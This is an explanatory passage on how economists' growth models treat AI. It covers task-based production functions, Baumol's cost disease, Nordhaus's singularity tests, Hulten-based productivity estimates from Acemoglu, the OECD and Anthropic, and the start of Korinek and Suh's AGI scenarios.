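# How economists' growth models of AI changed after large language models

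## How growth models treated automation before 2023

A growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to what produces it, chiefly workers, machines and knowledge, and describes how all of these change over time. Economists use such models to explain why some countries are richer than others and to project incomes decades ahead. Some also use them to study what happens when machines take over tasks that people do, and in the 2010s artificial intelligence (AI) became their main example.

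Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed how economists model AI and growth. Before 2023, most growth models treated AI as one more technology that takes over a limited set of tasks, as the loom and the tractor had done. Many newer models allow AI to do nearly all work, to run on computing power that firms can buy like any other equipment, and to improve quickly. Published results now range from small gains spread over a decade to world output growing by 30% a year or more. Economists at both ends of this range use much the same tools, most of which are older than the chatbots.

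### Output, productivity and who gets paid

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs. The standard version is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, and α is a number between zero and one. A stands for total factor productivity, or TFP: output per combined unit of labor and capital. Nobody observes A directly. Economists take the growth of output, subtract the growth of capital and labor weighted by their shares of income, and call what remains TFP growth, or the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow. If output and capital both grow 3% a year, labor grows 1% and capital's share is one-third, the inputs account for about 1.7 points of growth and TFP for the other 1.3.

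In a competitive economy, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. With this formula, workers receive a fraction 1−α of national income, called the labor share, and owners of capital receive α. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that growth rates and income shares had stayed roughly stable over long periods, with labor getting about two-thirds of income. Machines were replacing workers throughout those periods, so a model of automation has to fit that stability.

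### Output as a combination of tasks

To study automation, economists open up the production function and treat output as a combination of tasks, units of work that a person or a machine can do:

Y = A · [ ∫ X(i)^ρ di ]^(1/ρ)

Here X(i) is the amount of task i done, and the integral adds up all tasks, indexed from 0 to 1. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the relative price of two tasks changes by 1%, buyers change the ratio in which they use them by σ percent. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ is the same throughout. When σ = 1, it becomes the simpler multiplicative formula given earlier.

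An example with two tasks shows why this number matters so much. Suppose an economy consists of two equally weighted tasks, processing documents and caring for patients, and starts with one unit of each and an output of one. A machine then multiplies the amount of document processing, while the amount of care stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the documents | Output with 100 times | Output with unlimited documents |
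|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even free and unlimited document processing can only double output. Patient care is then the weak link, a task that stays scarce and so limits total output.

At an elasticity of 0.5, documents also fall from half of all spending to 9% when there are ten times as many, and to 1% when there are a hundred times as many. This is the mechanism behind the "cost disease" that William Baumol described in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which set out to explain the finances of cities. A barber today takes about as long to cut hair as a barber did in 1967. But barbers' wages have to keep up with wages in factories, where output per hour has multiplied, or nobody would cut hair, so haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.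 If people keep buying them anyway, sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending, and their slow growth has a growing effect on the growth of the whole economy.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little spending share, as Baumol's cost disease implies. The effect has been small, slowing total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

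### Zeira's machines and the new tasks

David Champernowne built the first task model in 1961, and Joseph Zeira turned it into a theory of growth. Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) used it mainly to explain why poor countries stay behind. In the model, producers buy a labor-saving machine only where wages are high enough that the machine costs less than the labor it replaces. Productive countries therefore automate first, and automation makes them even more productive. Workers lose the mechanized tasks, but those in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with, so their wages rise and the next machine becomes worth buying.

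Later writers use the version of this model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that became a book chapter in 2019. The paper reduces the model to the standard production function, with α reinterpreted as the share of tasks that machines do. Output per worker then grows in the long run at g/(1−α), where g is TFP growth. Growth exceeds g because extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. With TFP growth of 1% a year, incomes grow 1.5% a year when machines do a third of tasks, 2% when they do half, and 4% when they do three-quarters.

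The twentieth century contradicted that prediction. Automation spread, but American growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. In *Automation and Unemployment* (2018), Nakamura and Zeira conceded two failings of Zeira's original model: TFP growth is zero, and the labor share goes to zero in the long run.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offered the best-known correction to earlier models in a model they circulated in 2016 and published in 2018. In their model, automation has two opposing effects on wages. It displaces workers from the tasks that machines take over, which cuts the labor share of income. It also makes production cheaper and increases output, which raises demand for labor in the remaining tasks. The average wage equals the labor share times output per worker, so when automation cuts the labor share from 60% to 57%, wages rise only if output per worker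 grows by more than 5.3%.

Researchers in their model can also invent new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines, instead of looking for ways to automate old ones. If new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and so do growth and the labor share.

Nakamura and Zeira also let new tasks arrive. When tasks complement one another, a longer list of them makes production harder, so producers adopt every new task only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is above one. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid this requirement by having each new task replace an old one. Economists who share the task model therefore disagree about whether the elasticity is above or below one.

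### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues avoided Zeira's problem in a different way, without adding new tasks. They set the elasticity below one, so that Baumol's mechanism applies, and asked what happens as machines take over nearly everything. They explained that they modeled AI as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old so that they could check their assumptions against that history.

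The argument goes like this. Machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Spread the capital evenly over the automated tasks and the workers evenly over the others. Each automated task gets K/β of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1−β) of labor, and output is

Y = A · [ β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Automating one more task thins out the capital and crowds the workers together. A hundred workers on a hundred tasks make one per task; automate ninety of the tasks and there are ten workers on each of those left. Because the labor tasks are the weak links, this crowding is what raises output. When one collects the terms, automation has the same effect as multiplying every worker by

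C = (1−β)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the exponent is −2. If machines take over a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, say 1%, the human part, 1−β, shrinks by 1% a year and C grows by about 2% a year. This is mathematically the same as workers becoming 2% more productive every year, which in the textbook model gives steady growth of 2%. Fewer tasks are automated each year (0.5% of all tasks once machines do half of them, 0.1% once they do 90%), but growth does not slow, because each automated task concentrates the workforce more than the one before.

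Income shares also stabilize. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share rises from zero and levels off near one-third. Workers end up with about two-thirds of income, even as the fraction of tasks they do shrinks toward zero. Plausible round numbers give a similar result. If people save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and growth is 2%, the capital stock settles at about 2.9 times output and capital's share at 35%.

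The result depends on the pace of automation as well as on the elasticity. Restrepo pointed out to Aghion and colleagues that if automation runs too fast relative to investment, labor stops being the scarce input and capital's share rises to 100%. With the round numbers above, that happens once machines take over more than about 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth then settles at 15%. Aghion and colleagues set the pace by assumption and wrote that economists did not know enough to do better.

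The calculation also requires A to be constant, so that automation is the only technical progress and existing machines, such as tractors, never improve. When A instead grows 2% a year and the pace of automation is chosen to keep capital's share constant, growth speeds up decade after decade. The version closest to the American record alternates thirty-year spells of automation with thirty-year pauses, a pattern the paper calls highly stylized. The model shows that near-complete automation can go together with ordinary growth and a healthy labor share, but it gives little reason to expect that combination over the others.

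### Nordhaus looks for a singularity

Some computer scientists had predicted a "singularity", a point after which machine intelligence would make growth accelerate without limit. William Nordhaus looked for signs of one in national statistics. He first circulated the paper in 2015 and published the final version in 2021.

The model behind the tests has two inputs, labor and "information capital", and the long-run effect of cheaper computing depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If the elasticity is below one, further declines in the price of computing eventually stop affecting growth. If it is above one, information capital comes to account for nearly all production, and growth accelerates because information capital also produces more of itself. In one simulation, Nordhaus held labor constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth rose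 beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose sharply, because total income grew more than enough to offset the fall in labor's share toward zero.

An economy on that path should show certain symptoms, and Nordhaus checked American data for six of them.

| Symptom | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labor and capital above one | Close to one, and hard to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
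| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output drifted down after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though computer equipment itself had slipped | Weakly positive |
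| Hidden gains appearing as faster productivity outside the computer industries | No broad sign through 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus projected the trends behind the two positive results forward. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, the threshold he chose for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. At recent rates of increase, capital's share would not reach 80% until around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

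This is a sound description of the American economy up to 2015 but a much weaker forecast. The tests can detect a slow process already visible in national totals, but not the effects of a technology that firms have not yet installed. The one ambiguous result was for the elasticity, which is decisive in the theory, and the estimates of it come from decades in which machines helped with jobs or took over only parts of them. Nordhaus illustrated why that matters with the example of a cockpit, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

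### Full automation at the margins

Economists had already written a little about full automation, in which no human workers are needed. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected productivity to keep rising at about its usual pace. Nordhaus found these two beliefs hard to reconcile.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, usually dated 2001, took an ordinary growth model and counted labor as the sum of human workers and the machines able to replace them. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs, and their work makes human work more valuable, so wages rise. Once a machine costs less than the worker it can replace, firms can enlarge the workforce by buying more machines, and wages fall along with the price of computers. With computer prices halving every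 two years and other values that Hanson considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labor's weight in production falls from 25% to 5% but no further, output doubles every 27 months. Human-only jobs slow growth so little because Hanson set the elasticity of substitution between inputs at one, whereas at 0.5 they could have stopped the acceleration.

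Aghion and colleagues discussed the same possibilities in 2017, in a section of examples. If machines do every task, output becomes proportional to capital and the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, output can in principle become infinite in finite time. They then listed bottlenecks that might prevent these outcomes.

Trammell and Korinek (2020) reviewed such models in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. They put the models into a common framework and sorted them by how AI might end the stability of the growth rate or the labor share. They noted that most earlier writing on the singularity had no connection to standard economics.

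A year later Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization interested in how soon AI might transform the world, asked how likely the world was to see "explosive growth" by 2100, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) took models that economists had designed for the steady growth of recent times and changed one assumption, so that capital could substitute very well for labor. Most of the models then produced explosive growth. Davidson judged the outcome "plausible but far from certain" and, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), tentatively put its probability at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

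Professional forecasters expected much slower growth. In the survey Davidson relied on, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year through 2100, and the average forecast was 2.1%. The survey's designers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not asked about extreme outcomes, so the answers are better evidence of what economists had in mind than of what they had considered and rejected. The long-range projections Davidson examined are similar evidence, since most assumed that technology would improve at a constant rate and took the number of workers from outside the model, often from United Nations population tables.

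The equations for full automation were therefore available well before 2023. Few economists, however, had calibrated them, that is, chosen numbers that make the model match a real economy and then used it to forecast. Doing so seemed worthwhile only to someone who took full automation seriously. Charles Jones, who had helped write the 2017 examples, made it a central question in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he asks what economics has to say if machines can perform every human task more cheaply.

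## Estimates that add up savings on a fixed set of tasks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months economists were estimating how such systems would affect productivity. Most of them set aside full automation and instead took the tasks people already do, estimated how much time or money a language model could save on each, and added up the savings. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, the best known, was a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. Other economists used nearly the same formula and got results more than ten times as large.

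### Hulten's theorem

The adding up rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If a task becomes slightly more productive, total factor productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the task's share of spending. For many tasks at once,

TFP growth = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + s₃·g₃ + …

where s is what the economy spends on a task as a share of GDP, and g is the percentage gain in productivity at that task. If document processing accounts for half of all spending and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 5%.

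These estimates don't use the elasticity of substitution, which strongly affected the results of the earlier models. Hulten could leave it out because he assumed that firms had already divided their workers and machines among tasks in the cheapest way. Near that arrangement, moving a few people from one task to another hardly changes costs. So when a task gets slightly cheaper, nearly all of the saving comes directly from that task, not from any reshuffling that follows. An economist can make the estimate with only two numbers per task, a share and a gain, without knowing how the tasks fit together.

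This shortcut works only if markets are efficient, so that spending on a task reflects what the task contributes, and if the gains are small.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The whole estimate fits in three lines:

20% of work exposed to AI × 23% of that worth automating within ten years = 4.6% of work affected

27% of labor saved × labor's share of the cost, just over 0.53 = 14.4% of cost saved

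4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

The second line accounts for the costs of a task other than wages. If a firm spends $100 on a task, about $53 goes to workers and the rest to equipment, software and office space. Cutting the labor cost by 27% then saves about $14.

Spread over the decade, the 0.66% gain in TFP is less than 0.07% a year. American TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, so it rises that much in eight months. GDP would gain somewhat more, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more equipment. Including that investment, Acemoglu estimated that GDP would rise by 0.93–1.16% over ten years, or by up to about 1.5% if firms invest as much as they did in earlier waves of automation.

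Acemoglu considered even 0.66% too high because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and whose results anyone can judge. Much of the remaining work is harder because the right decision depends on the circumstances and there is no clear measure of success for an AI system to learn from. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to 0.53%. The same reduction would result if a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on it as on the easy work.

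### How much work AI can do

The 20% is based on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues measured exposure, the share of tasks that AI can do or speed up. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 read the descriptions and judged how much a language model could help with each task. Nobody tested AI on the tasks, so exposure measures informed opinion about what AI could do in 2023.

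One of the study's scales sorts tasks by how much of the work AI could complete at high quality. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) traced Acemoglu's 20% to a particular reading of this scale.

| How much of the task AI could do | Score in the original study | Weight in Acemoglu's estimate | Weight in Arnon's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
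| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting exposed share of the economy | about 38% | 20% | 40% |

Acemoglu and Arnon both meant to count tasks of which AI could do more than half. Acemoglu read the score of 0.5 as "half the task" and left out the tasks with that score, although it was defined as 50% to 90% of the task. He therefore counted only tasks that AI could do almost entirely. Arnon's reading follows the original definitions more closely, and using it would double Acemoglu's result if nothing else changed.

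Exposure also varies widely between occupations. By Arnon's measure, AI could do 76% of the work in office and administrative support and 63% in computing and mathematics, but only 9% in construction.

### How much of it is worth automating

A firm may not automate a task that a machine could do if the machine costs too much. Acemoglu took the share worth automating, 23%, from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). That study covers only computer vision (systems that interpret images), not language models.

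Svanberg and colleagues went through O*NET by hand and picked out 420 tasks that involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects or reading medical scans. They surveyed people who knew the jobs, getting about nine answers per task, to learn how accurate a system would have to be. Then they estimated what it would cost a firm to build a system that accurate and run it for five years, and compared that cost with the wages the system would replace.

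"Beyond AI Exposure" uses the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients, so a computer vision system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. In the base case, the system costs almost $1.8 million to build and another $243,000 a year to maintain. Only large firms with many people doing the same task can save enough to cover these costs. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of American pay, and automation would be cheaper than workers for tasks that make up 23% of that pay.

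When Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions, no single change raised the share above 33%. The share reached 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team. These results give good reason to think that custom-built vision systems will spread slowly.

These findings are less informative about language models, because a firm that wants help with reports or customer emails can rent an existing general-purpose model and avoid most of the upfront cost that held the bakery back. Svanberg and colleagues named such shared services as one of the two main ways automation could speed up. The 23% figure is also based on costs in 2023, but Acemoglu applied it to the following ten years.

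*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. This is often the cheapest choice, because a system that is good enough for most cases can cost a small fraction of one that is nearly perfect. Firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. If all firms doing the same task could use the same system, that share would be much higher, and firms that adopted the system would usually automate most of the task. Li and colleagues expected the same logic to apply to language models.

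### How much labor AI saves

The 27% is the average of two results, 40% and 14%. The 40% comes from an experiment by Noy and Zhang, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including, according to MIT News, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, with extra pay for good work. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT. They took 40% less time, and graders rated their writing higher.

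The second result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of 5,179 customer support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to some agents earlier than to others. The assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Agents with access resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained 34%, while the most experienced gained hardly anything.

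The two numbers measure different things. Resolving 14% more problems per hour means spending 12% less time on each, so the average time saving is 26% rather than 27%. This hardly changes the estimate. The choice of experiments matters more. Arnon lists others in which programmers finished a JavaScript task 56% faster, software developers completed 26% more tasks, and consultants completed 12% more. Arnon settled on an average of about 25%, close to Acemoglu's figure. In *Don't Believe the AI Hype*, Acemoglu argued that savings far above 27% would exceed those in existing studies and what firms had gained from more promising technologies such as industrial robots. This was a fair claim about the average in 2024, though savings in some experiments were already much larger.

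These experiments could overstate the savings from AI because researchers chose short, well-defined tasks, for which AI is unusually well suited. They could also understate the savings, since participants were using early models and had barely learned how to use them.

The 23% and the 27% also refer to different uses of AI. Svanberg and colleagues asked when a machine could replace the worker on a task, while in both experiments people kept the task and used AI to do it faster. A firm that replaced the worker would save all of the wages for that task and pay for the system instead. Acemoglu's formula multiplies the share of tasks where a machine could replace the worker by the typical saving when AI only assists the worker. A consistent estimate could count the wider set of tasks where AI assists workers, with modest savings on each, or only the tasks where it replaces them, with larger savings.

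### The same method with other inputs

Other economists kept Acemoglu's approach but replaced the parts they doubted. Their results come in different units, and some are totals for a decade while others are yearly rates, so the table below converts them all to growth in output per worker (labor productivity). Dividing Acemoglu's 0.66% by labor's share of cost, which allows for the extra investment, gives 1.2% over ten years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) used the same yearly figure for comparison in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*.

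| Estimate | Added growth in output per worker, percentage points a year | Output per worker after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.1 | 1% higher |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15, or about 0.25 with extra investment | 1.5–2.5% higher |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.4–0.9 | 4–9% higher |
| OECD, 2025, for the US and UK | 0.4–1.3 | 4–14% higher |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | about 1 | 10% higher |
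| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | about 1.5 | 16% higher |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 | 20% higher |
| Anthropic, 2026, corrected for failed tasks | 1.0–1.2 | 10–13% higher |

Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that computers and the internet added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. The estimates at the top of the table are so small that AI would hardly show up in national statistics, while those near the bottom would match or somewhat exceed the gains from that boom.

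The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that projects the effects of economic policy, published Arnon's estimate. Arnon doubled the exposed share to 40% and kept the 23% figure from computer vision, so AI affects just under 10% of the economy at first and about 15% after two decades. Arnon also assumed that labor savings rise from 25% to 40% as the technology improves. The result is still small because adoption takes time. Earlier technologies such as the personal computer reached 40–50% of workers in their first decade, and Arnon assumed a similar course for AI. In this projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and a peak of 0.2 points in 2032. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Once every firm that can profit from AI has it, growth returns almost to its old rate.

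The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has published several versions of its estimate. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), the first, put the gain at 0.25–0.6 points of TFP a year. A newer version gives a range of 0.3–0.9, according to a summary reproduced by the Japanese economics blogger himaginary in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). The main change from Acemoglu's method is that the OECD economists replaced the 23% with a projection of the share of firms that will use AI regularly in their core business. Their slow projection follows the spread of electricity, the medium one computers and the internet, and the fast one mobile phones. In these projections, between 30% and about 60% of American firms use AI this way by 2034.

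Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD also calculated the gains by sector and country. AI can help with 50–80% of tasks in finance, software, publishing and professional services, but only about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. They therefore expected smaller gains in Italy and Japan (0.2–0.8 points a year) than in the United States and Britain, where the most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the economy. They assumed that AI raises productivity by 30% at the tasks it helps with and counted all of it as TFP. This gain per task is about twice the 14.4% cost saving in Acemoglu's estimate. Most of the remaining difference between the two estimates comes from how much work AI affects.

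Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got about one point a year, partly by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions and partly by rerunning Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs. Goldman Sachs published its estimate in 2023, before Acemoglu's. Its economists judged that AI could do about a quarter of current work and assumed that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Their estimate of 1.5 points applies to the ten years after most firms have adopted AI, whenever that happens, so it is not a forecast for the 2020s.

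### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

The highest figure in the table comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells the language model Claude. In November 2025 the company had Claude estimate, for 100,000 of its conversations with users, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and that using AI saved about 80% of the time.

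The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and had Claude estimate the share of working time each occupation spends on each task. They weighted the savings by wages, assumed no savings on tasks missing from the sample, and assumed that within ten years the whole American economy would use AI as effectively as these users did. Under these assumptions, AI would raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points and annual TFP growth by 1.1 points. Anthropic presented the result as an illustration of what current models could do, because it did not account for slow adoption or better models.

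The 80% is hard to compare with the experiments because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. Randomized trials, which measured total time, found savings between 14% and 56%, and in some cases AI made people slower. Users also bring Claude the tasks it handles well, but the estimate treats every instance of a task in the economy as equally suitable. On 1,000 real software tasks, though, Claude's time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, close to the 0.50 for the developers, who knew the projects. Claude tended to overestimate the time for short tasks and underestimate it for long ones.

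Two months later, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) addressed another gap, that Claude sometimes fails. They multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, again as judged by Claude. In ordinary conversations the success rate was around two-thirds. When businesses sent tasks to Claude automatically through their own software, it was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% for those that would take five hours or more. The correction lowered the estimate from 1.8 to 1.2 points a year for conversations and to 1.0 for business use.

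A footnote in the same report describes a choice that matters even more. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that occurred at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8. If they had counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. How much weight to give rare uses is a matter of judgment, because a few people using Claude for a task shows that AI can help with it somewhere but is little evidence that AI will speed it up everywhere.

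### When the savings are large

All these estimates use Hulten's theorem or something close to it, and the theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed that for larger changes the elasticity of substitution matters again, along with features such as the links between industries. This is because the theorem weights each gain by the task's share of spending before the change. As a task gets cheaper, its share moves, and later savings count for more or less than the first ones.

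The previous section's example of an economy made up of document processing and patient care shows how large the error is. Suppose each activity starts with half of all spending, and workers can now move between them when documents become cheaper to process.

| | Output gain if documents cost 10% less | Output gain if documents cost 90% less | Documents' share of spending after a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
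| Hulten's theorem | 5.4% | 216% | 50%, by assumption |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 5.3% | 131% | 24% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 5.4% | 216% | 50% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 5.6% | 450% | 91% |

The elasticity makes almost no difference for a 10% saving, but for a 90% saving the theorem is right only if the elasticity is one. The theorem overstates the gain if the elasticity is below one, because documents' share of spending shrinks, and understates it if the elasticity is above one.

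Baqaee and Farhi were interested mainly in losses, which the theorem understates when an input is hard to replace. In an earlier draft, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2017), they applied their method to the oil crises of the 1970s. Oil was a small part of the world economy, so the theorem implied a loss of 0.7% of world GDP. But oil was hard to replace, and its share of spending rose as it became scarce. Accounting for this raised the estimate to 2.4%.

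Acemoglu's estimate is low because of its inputs, not because of the theorem. A saving of 14.4% on 4.6% of the economy is small enough for the theorem to approximate the total well. An exact calculation that treats the rest of the economy as a single other task gives 0.69% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.77% at an elasticity of 2, compared with his 0.66%.

Anthropic's estimate is much more exposed to this problem, since a time saving of 80% makes a worker five times as fast. The method of measuring the gain also matters when savings are this large. Anthropic uses logarithms, as the exact statement of the theorem requires, so it counts an 80% cut in a task's time as a gain of 161%, the natural logarithm of five. Acemoglu multiplies by the percentage of cost saved, which would give 80%. For a saving of 27%, the two methods give much closer results, 31% and 27%.

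Following a suggestion by Restrepo, Appel and colleagues tested how much the elasticity matters. They kept the simple sum across occupations but let tasks within each occupation complement or replace one another. A teacher, for example, may prepare lessons much faster but still spend as many hours in the classroom. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, the estimated gain fell from 1.8 points to 0.7–0.9, or 0.6–0.8 after correcting for failed tasks. With an elasticity of 1.5, workers could concentrate on the tasks AI speeds up most, and the gain before that correction rose to 2.2–2.6 points. The test probably understates the range because it leaves out bottlenecks between occupations.

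### What the method leaves out

Hulten's formula multiplies the gain on each task by what people already spend on that task, so it leaves out the value of products that don't exist yet. It also uses AI's abilities at the time of the estimate, unless the economist adds a guess about improvement, as Arnon did. And it ignores the possibility that AI could speed up research and so raise productivity in tasks that AI doesn't perform.

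Acemoglu knew this and gave reasons for leaving these gains out. He distinguished four ways in which AI could raise productivity: by taking over tasks, by helping people with the tasks they keep, by improving machines at tasks already automated, and by creating new tasks. He estimated the gains from the first two. He did not expect scientific discoveries to change production much within his ten-year horizon. He also pointed out that some new tasks could add to GDP while leaving people worse off, for instance by making online manipulation more effective.

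Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, attacked both decisions. It criticized Acemoglu for ruling out the gains from better science and found his treatment of welfare odd. Acemoglu had given the example of AI's growing energy use, which would raise measured GDP without making people better off. The post replied that when people want more of a service, the cost of providing it does not cancel what they gain.

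The first objection is the more important one. Ten years is a reasonable limit for a forecast, and a discovery often takes longer than that to reach factories and hospitals. But 0.66% is not a full measure of what AI is worth, because it leaves out the gains from innovation, which many economists expect to be the largest. Anthropic and Arnon both say their estimates exclude innovation too. All the estimates in the table above are therefore better evidence about the use of existing AI on existing work than about growth in the 2030s and after.

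Writing in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu admitted "a huge degree of uncertainty" and said that models might soon do much more than his 4.6%, or that AI might transform science. In an article carried by The Irish Times (2024), he said he would reconsider if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks. He expected far less, because he saw AI as useful mainly in office work such as summarizing data and recognizing patterns. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he put this work at about 5% of the economy.

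Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed since. In April 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he rejected predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that widespread automation was only a few years away. In June he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55% over ten years, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated. He hoped for larger gains from AI that lets workers offer new services. But the inputs to his estimate are still based on the models and prices of 2023. To keep the same estimate as the technology improves, he has to argue that the improvement does not matter for most work, and he does so on the grounds that AI still handles context and judgment badly.

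In the same interview he said that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work people do. He doubted that AGI was near. Economists who think it might be near cannot use a fixed list of tasks, because in their models AI can do more tasks each year.

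## Models in which AI's abilities keep growing

A list of the tasks AI can do goes out of date with each new model. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh replaced the list with a moving boundary. Machines can do every task below the boundary, only people can do the tasks above it, and the boundary rises as computing power grows. If it passes the last task, the economy has reached AGI, which Korinek and Suh define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can perform. Output grows in all four of their main scenarios. Wages rise steadily in one, collapse permanently in two, and collapse and then recover in the fourth.

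### Ranking tasks by the computing power they need

Korinek and Suh divide work into much smaller tasks than the O*NET database does. O*NET lists teaching economics as a single task, which they split into recalling theories, preparing slides, interpreting students' questions, reading their faces and so on. At this level, they argue, new jobs contain no new tasks. A prompt engineer sets a goal, writes an instruction, reads the output and decides whether to try again, and people did all of this long before chatbots. Their model therefore has no equivalent of the new tasks that protect workers in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

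They then rank the pieces by compute, the computing power a machine needs to do each one. This ranking differs from what people find difficult. Adding up a column of numbers takes a computer almost no effort, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot of computation, though most people do it without thinking. The boundary, I, rises at a constant rate g:

I = I₀ · e^(gt)

How many tasks machines gain as the boundary rises depends on how the tasks are spread along the scale. Korinek and Suh considered two possibilities. In the first, difficulty has no upper limit, and the share of tasks above the boundary is

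1 − Φ(I) = I^(−λ)

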